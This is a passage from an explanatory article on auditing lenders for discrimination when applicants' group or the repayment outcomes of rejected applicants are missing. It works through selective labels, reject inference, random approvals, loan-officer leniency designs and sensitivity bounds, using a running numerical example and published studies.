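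The researchers also averaged the disparity over all the populations that fit each pair of tables, and found this average a reasonably accurate estimate of the true disparity. Its mean error was −0.2 points for demographic disparity and −0.01 for the ratio. But errors in individual audits had a spread of about 15 points for demographic disparity and 0.41 for the ratio, which is large for a regulator deciding a single case.

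The small mean error probably reflects how the populations were generated. If the random draw treats the two ethnic groups alike, the true disparities average zero over many simulations, and an auditor who always reported a disparity of zero would also have a mean error near zero. If the draw also makes every population equally likely, all the populations that fit a matching pair of tables are equally likely to be the true one, so their average is the best guess by construction.

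Real lenders are not random draws of this kind. The running example has the same structure, with decision, neighbourhood and group as the three variables. Averaging over its feasible populations gives a disparity of 40 points, but the true disparity is 10 points.

Ramineni and colleagues also tested the method on three standard real datasets, covering income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS) and German credit, each reduced to three yes-or-no variables. The range again contained the true value. For the income data, every possible selection-rate ratio between women and men was below 0.8, so the model failed the four-fifths rule of thumb. But the researchers made both tables from the same people, so the tests don't show how the method performs when the tables cover different populations.

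In a separate test with all the variables, they assumed conditional independence given the variables that both tables share. The resulting error in the ratio was almost zero for COMPAS, 0.05 for Adult and 0.18 for German credit. An error of 0.18 could easily move a lender's ratio across the four-fifths threshold.

### Repayment is known only for approved applicants

Now suppose that the lender's files do record group, but show repayment only for people who received a loan. Researchers call this the **selective labels** problem. The table divides the 200 applicants of the running example in a way that fits the earlier figures:

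| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 45 | 40 |
| Approved and defaulted | 10 | 5 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 45 | 55 |

Demographic disparity does not depend on repayment, so it is still 10 points. The positive predictive value gap concerns only approved applicants, whose outcomes the lender knows. Their repayment rates are 82% for group a and 89% for group b, a gap of −7 points.

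The true positive rate also depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. In group a, this could be any number from none to all 45, so the rate is between 50% and 100%. In group b, it is between 42% and 100%. The equal opportunity gap can therefore be anything from −50 to +58 points. By the same reasoning, the true negative rate gap can be anything from −92 to +82 points. The negative predictive value gap can be anything from −100 to +100 points, because it concerns only rejected applicants, and the data don't show whether they would have repaid.

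Without further assumptions, an auditor can never determine the direction of the equal opportunity gap from such data. It is always possible that no rejected applicant would have repaid, in which case both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and the gap is zero. The direction of the gap in true negative rates can't be determined either, because both rates are zero if every rejected applicant would have repaid.

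The data still show that the lender in this example violates equalized odds. Equal true positive rates would require a to have more repayers than b, in the ratio 45 to 40. Equal true negative rates would require a to have twice as many defaulters as b. Both cannot hold, because a would then have more repayers and more defaulters than b, but each group has 100 applicants. The data do not show which group the gap in either rate favours.

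Studying only approved applicants, as analysts sometimes do to avoid the problem, is useless for measuring equal opportunity. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap among approved people is always zero, because all of them are approved.

Even the positive predictive value gap can be harder to measure than the table suggests. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which supplied data for two studies, has outcomes only for loans that it approved and the applicant accepted, so approved applicants who borrowed elsewhere have no outcome. Both studies also counted only defaults within five months, so they may have missed many later ones.

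### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders often predict how rejected applicants would have behaved from the behaviour of similar borrowers, a practice called reject inference. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, state two conditions under which such predictions identify the error rates. Among applicants with the same recorded features X, approval must be unrelated to whether they would repay. And every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. If μ(X) is the repayment rate of approved people with features X, and the decision depends only on X, the true positive rate of group a is

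E[Ŷ × μ(X) | A = a] / E[μ(X) | A = a]

The two conditions are hard to satisfy together. A fully automated lender considers only recorded features, so the first condition holds, but it may reject everyone with certain features and never learn whether they would have repaid. Loan officers may approve some applicants of every kind, but they also respond to things the files do not record.

The running example shows what happens when the first condition fails. Suppose the auditor assumes that rejected applicants would repay at the same rate as approved applicants from the same neighbourhood, which is 89% in the high-income neighbourhood and 74% in the low-income one. That implies about 78 repayers among the 100 rejected applicants, when there are actually 45. The lender's overall true positive rate then appears to be 52% instead of 65%. The estimate is too low because the lender recognises repayers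 better than it could from neighbourhood alone.

Valdrighi and colleagues derive the general error. For each group, the estimated true positive rate equals the true one multiplied by

1 − r × ε / φ

where r is the group's rejection rate, ε is its predicted minus its actual repayment rate among rejected applicants, and φ is the share of the whole group that counts as repayers after filling in the predictions. If the true rate is 65% for both groups but this factor is 0.9 for a and 0.7 for b, the estimates are 58.5% and 45.5%. An equal opportunity gap of 13 points appears where none exists.

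Coston and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank, 45% of which led to a loan. To have outcomes for everyone, they simulated funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to the bank's records. They measured the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and others. Evaluating only on people who obtained loans understated this disparity for every method they tried. Filling in the missing outcomes helped them find models with smaller disparities and similar accuracy. But the simulation used only the recorded features, so the first condition was guaranteed to hold.

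Some decisions can be made without the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender approves 90 of 100 applicants with certain features, and 60 of those 90 default. Rejecting all 100 would reduce errors, whatever the ten rejected applicants would have done. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop this idea for data that record group. If a lender's yes-or-no rule is an inefficient compromise between accuracy and demographic parity whatever the missing outcomes are, they can construct an alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without increasing demographic disparity. This could help a plaintiff show that a less discriminatory model exists, but it does not reveal the equal opportunity gap.

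### Random approvals and lenient loan officers

A lender can obtain the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. Suppose each group has 10,000 applicants, with the same proportions as in the table above, and the lender approves a random 2% of those it would reject, which is 90 people from a and 110 from b. If 30 of the 90 and 60 of the 110 repay, the auditor can estimate that 1,500 of the 4,500 rejected members of a and 3,000 of the 5,500 rejected members of b would have repaid. The true positive rates of the lender's ordinary decisions are then 75% and 57%, a gap of 18 points with a margin of error of about 7. This method requires no assumption about rejected applicants, but the lender must accept some extra defaults.

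Differences between loan officers can provide similar information without an experiment. If a lender assigns applicants to officers at random, each officer sees the same mix of people, so one officer's approvals reveal something about the applicants another would reject. Suppose the table above describes a strict officer, and a lenient colleague has these results:

| Per 100 applicants seen by the lenient officer | Group a | Group b |
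|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 58 | 60 |
| Approved and defaulted | 27 | 20 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 15 | 20 |

Between 58 and 73 of every 100 applicants from a would repay, and between 60 and 80 of every 100 from b. Because of the random assignment, the same limits apply to the strict officer's applicants. That officer's true positive rate is therefore between 62% and 78% for a and between 50% and 67% for b. The equal opportunity gap must now be between −5 and +28 points, whereas before it could be between −50 and +58.

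*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) includes bounds of this kind in a general method. These bounds use the tightest limits that any decision-maker provides for applicants with the same recorded features.

To get a single value, an auditor needs a further assumption. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, derive a formula for this value. With two officers, it divides the difference in their approved repayers by the difference in their approvals. In the example this gives a repayment rate of 13 / 30, or 43%, for a and 20 / 35, or 57%, for b. Both figures are impossible, because at least 58% of a and 60% of b would repay. The formula treats the people whom only the lenient officer approves as typical of all applicants, but they are usually riskier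 than the people both officers approve. Chen, Li and Mao call the assumptions behind exact identification overly strong, and also derive bounds that do not need this assumption.

Another approach is to extrapolate from actual officers to an imaginary one who approves everyone. As *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the nearly random assignment of bail judges to compare how judges treated defendants of different races who would have behaved the same way after release. Extending a straight line through the two officers' results gives estimated repayment rates of about 64% for a and 71% for b. The strict officer's equal opportunity gap would then be 14 points, fairly close to the 18 found with random approvals. But no data show whether the line continues beyond the most lenient officer.

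*Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to such studies, explains that all these methods require officers to affect repayment only through the decision to lend. If lenient officers also offer lower interest rates, their borrowers may repay more often for that reason. The methods also need differences in leniency, so they don't work for a lender that uses one model for all its decisions.

### Limits on how different rejected applicants can be

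Without random approvals or several decision-makers, an auditor can assume a limit on how much rejected applicants differ from approved ones. Rambachan and colleagues allow people without loans to default at a higher rate than borrowers with the same recorded features, up to a chosen multiple. In the first table above, where group is recorded, suppose rejected members of each group are between one and five times as likely to default as approved ones. The equal opportunity gap then lies between −7 and +47 points, compared with −50 to +58 without this limit.

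The researchers applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank, about a third of which led to loans. They compared how well a credit score predicted default for applicants with incomes below and above the median. Among borrowers, the score's mean squared error was 24% larger for the lower-income group. The two groups' errors could be equal among all applicants only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

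They found no clear difference between the income groups in how well the score ranked applicants by risk. The AUC was 0.62 for the lower-income group and 0.60 for the higher-income group. If people without loans could be up to 1.25 times as likely to default, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.65 for the lower-income group and from 0.57 to 0.65 for the higher-income group. Some conclusions about a model therefore hold even if borrowers and rejected applicants differ quite a lot, though a small difference is enough to overturn others.

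A related outcome can also help. For example, the auditor may be able to see whether a rejected applicant defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues show how to turn such records into bounds, provided the related outcome is as informative about rejected applicants as about approved ones.

In medicine, records from before a treatment existed can show how untreated patients fare. Byun, Sam and colleagues used such records to study the allocation of Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug (*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, 2024). They found racial inequity that unrecorded factors could explain only if those factors were stronger than important recorded ones. Lending has no equivalent records, because no one can observe repayment before the lender makes loans.

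### When group and repayment are both missing

A car lender's auditor usually faces both gaps in the data. In the running example, the disparities, in percentage points, could be:

| Gap (a minus b) | Only rejected applicants' repayment missing | Only group missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | +10 | −14 to +94 | −14 to +94 |
| Equal opportunity | −50 to +58 | −56 to +100 | −62 to +100 |
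| True negative rate | −92 to +82 | −100 to +54 | −100 to +100 |
| Positive predictive value | −7 | −30 to +100 | −30 to +100 |
| Negative predictive value | −100 to +100 | −100 to +78 | −100 to +100 |

The equal opportunity gap is lowest, at −62, if group a has only 35 of the 85 approved repayers and 57 of the 100 rejected applicants, and if all of a's rejected applicants would have repaid while all of b's would have defaulted.

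The missing outcomes widen that range only a little because neighbourhood predicts group so poorly. They widen it much more when the proxy is good. The range from +25 to +57.5 points, found earlier for neighbourhoods that are 95% and 5% group a, becomes −35 to +84 if the auditor knows repayment only for approved applicants. Recording everyone's group would then narrow the range only slightly. If approvals, repayments and rejections within each neighbourhood were divided between the groups in proportion to their numbers, the range would still be −32 to +76.

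A lender that wants to measure its own equal opportunity gap therefore needs to know the protected class of both the ordinary borrowers who repay and the people it approves at random who repay. A lender testing its own compliance could ask a sample of each to report it, though the result would still depend on who chose to answer.
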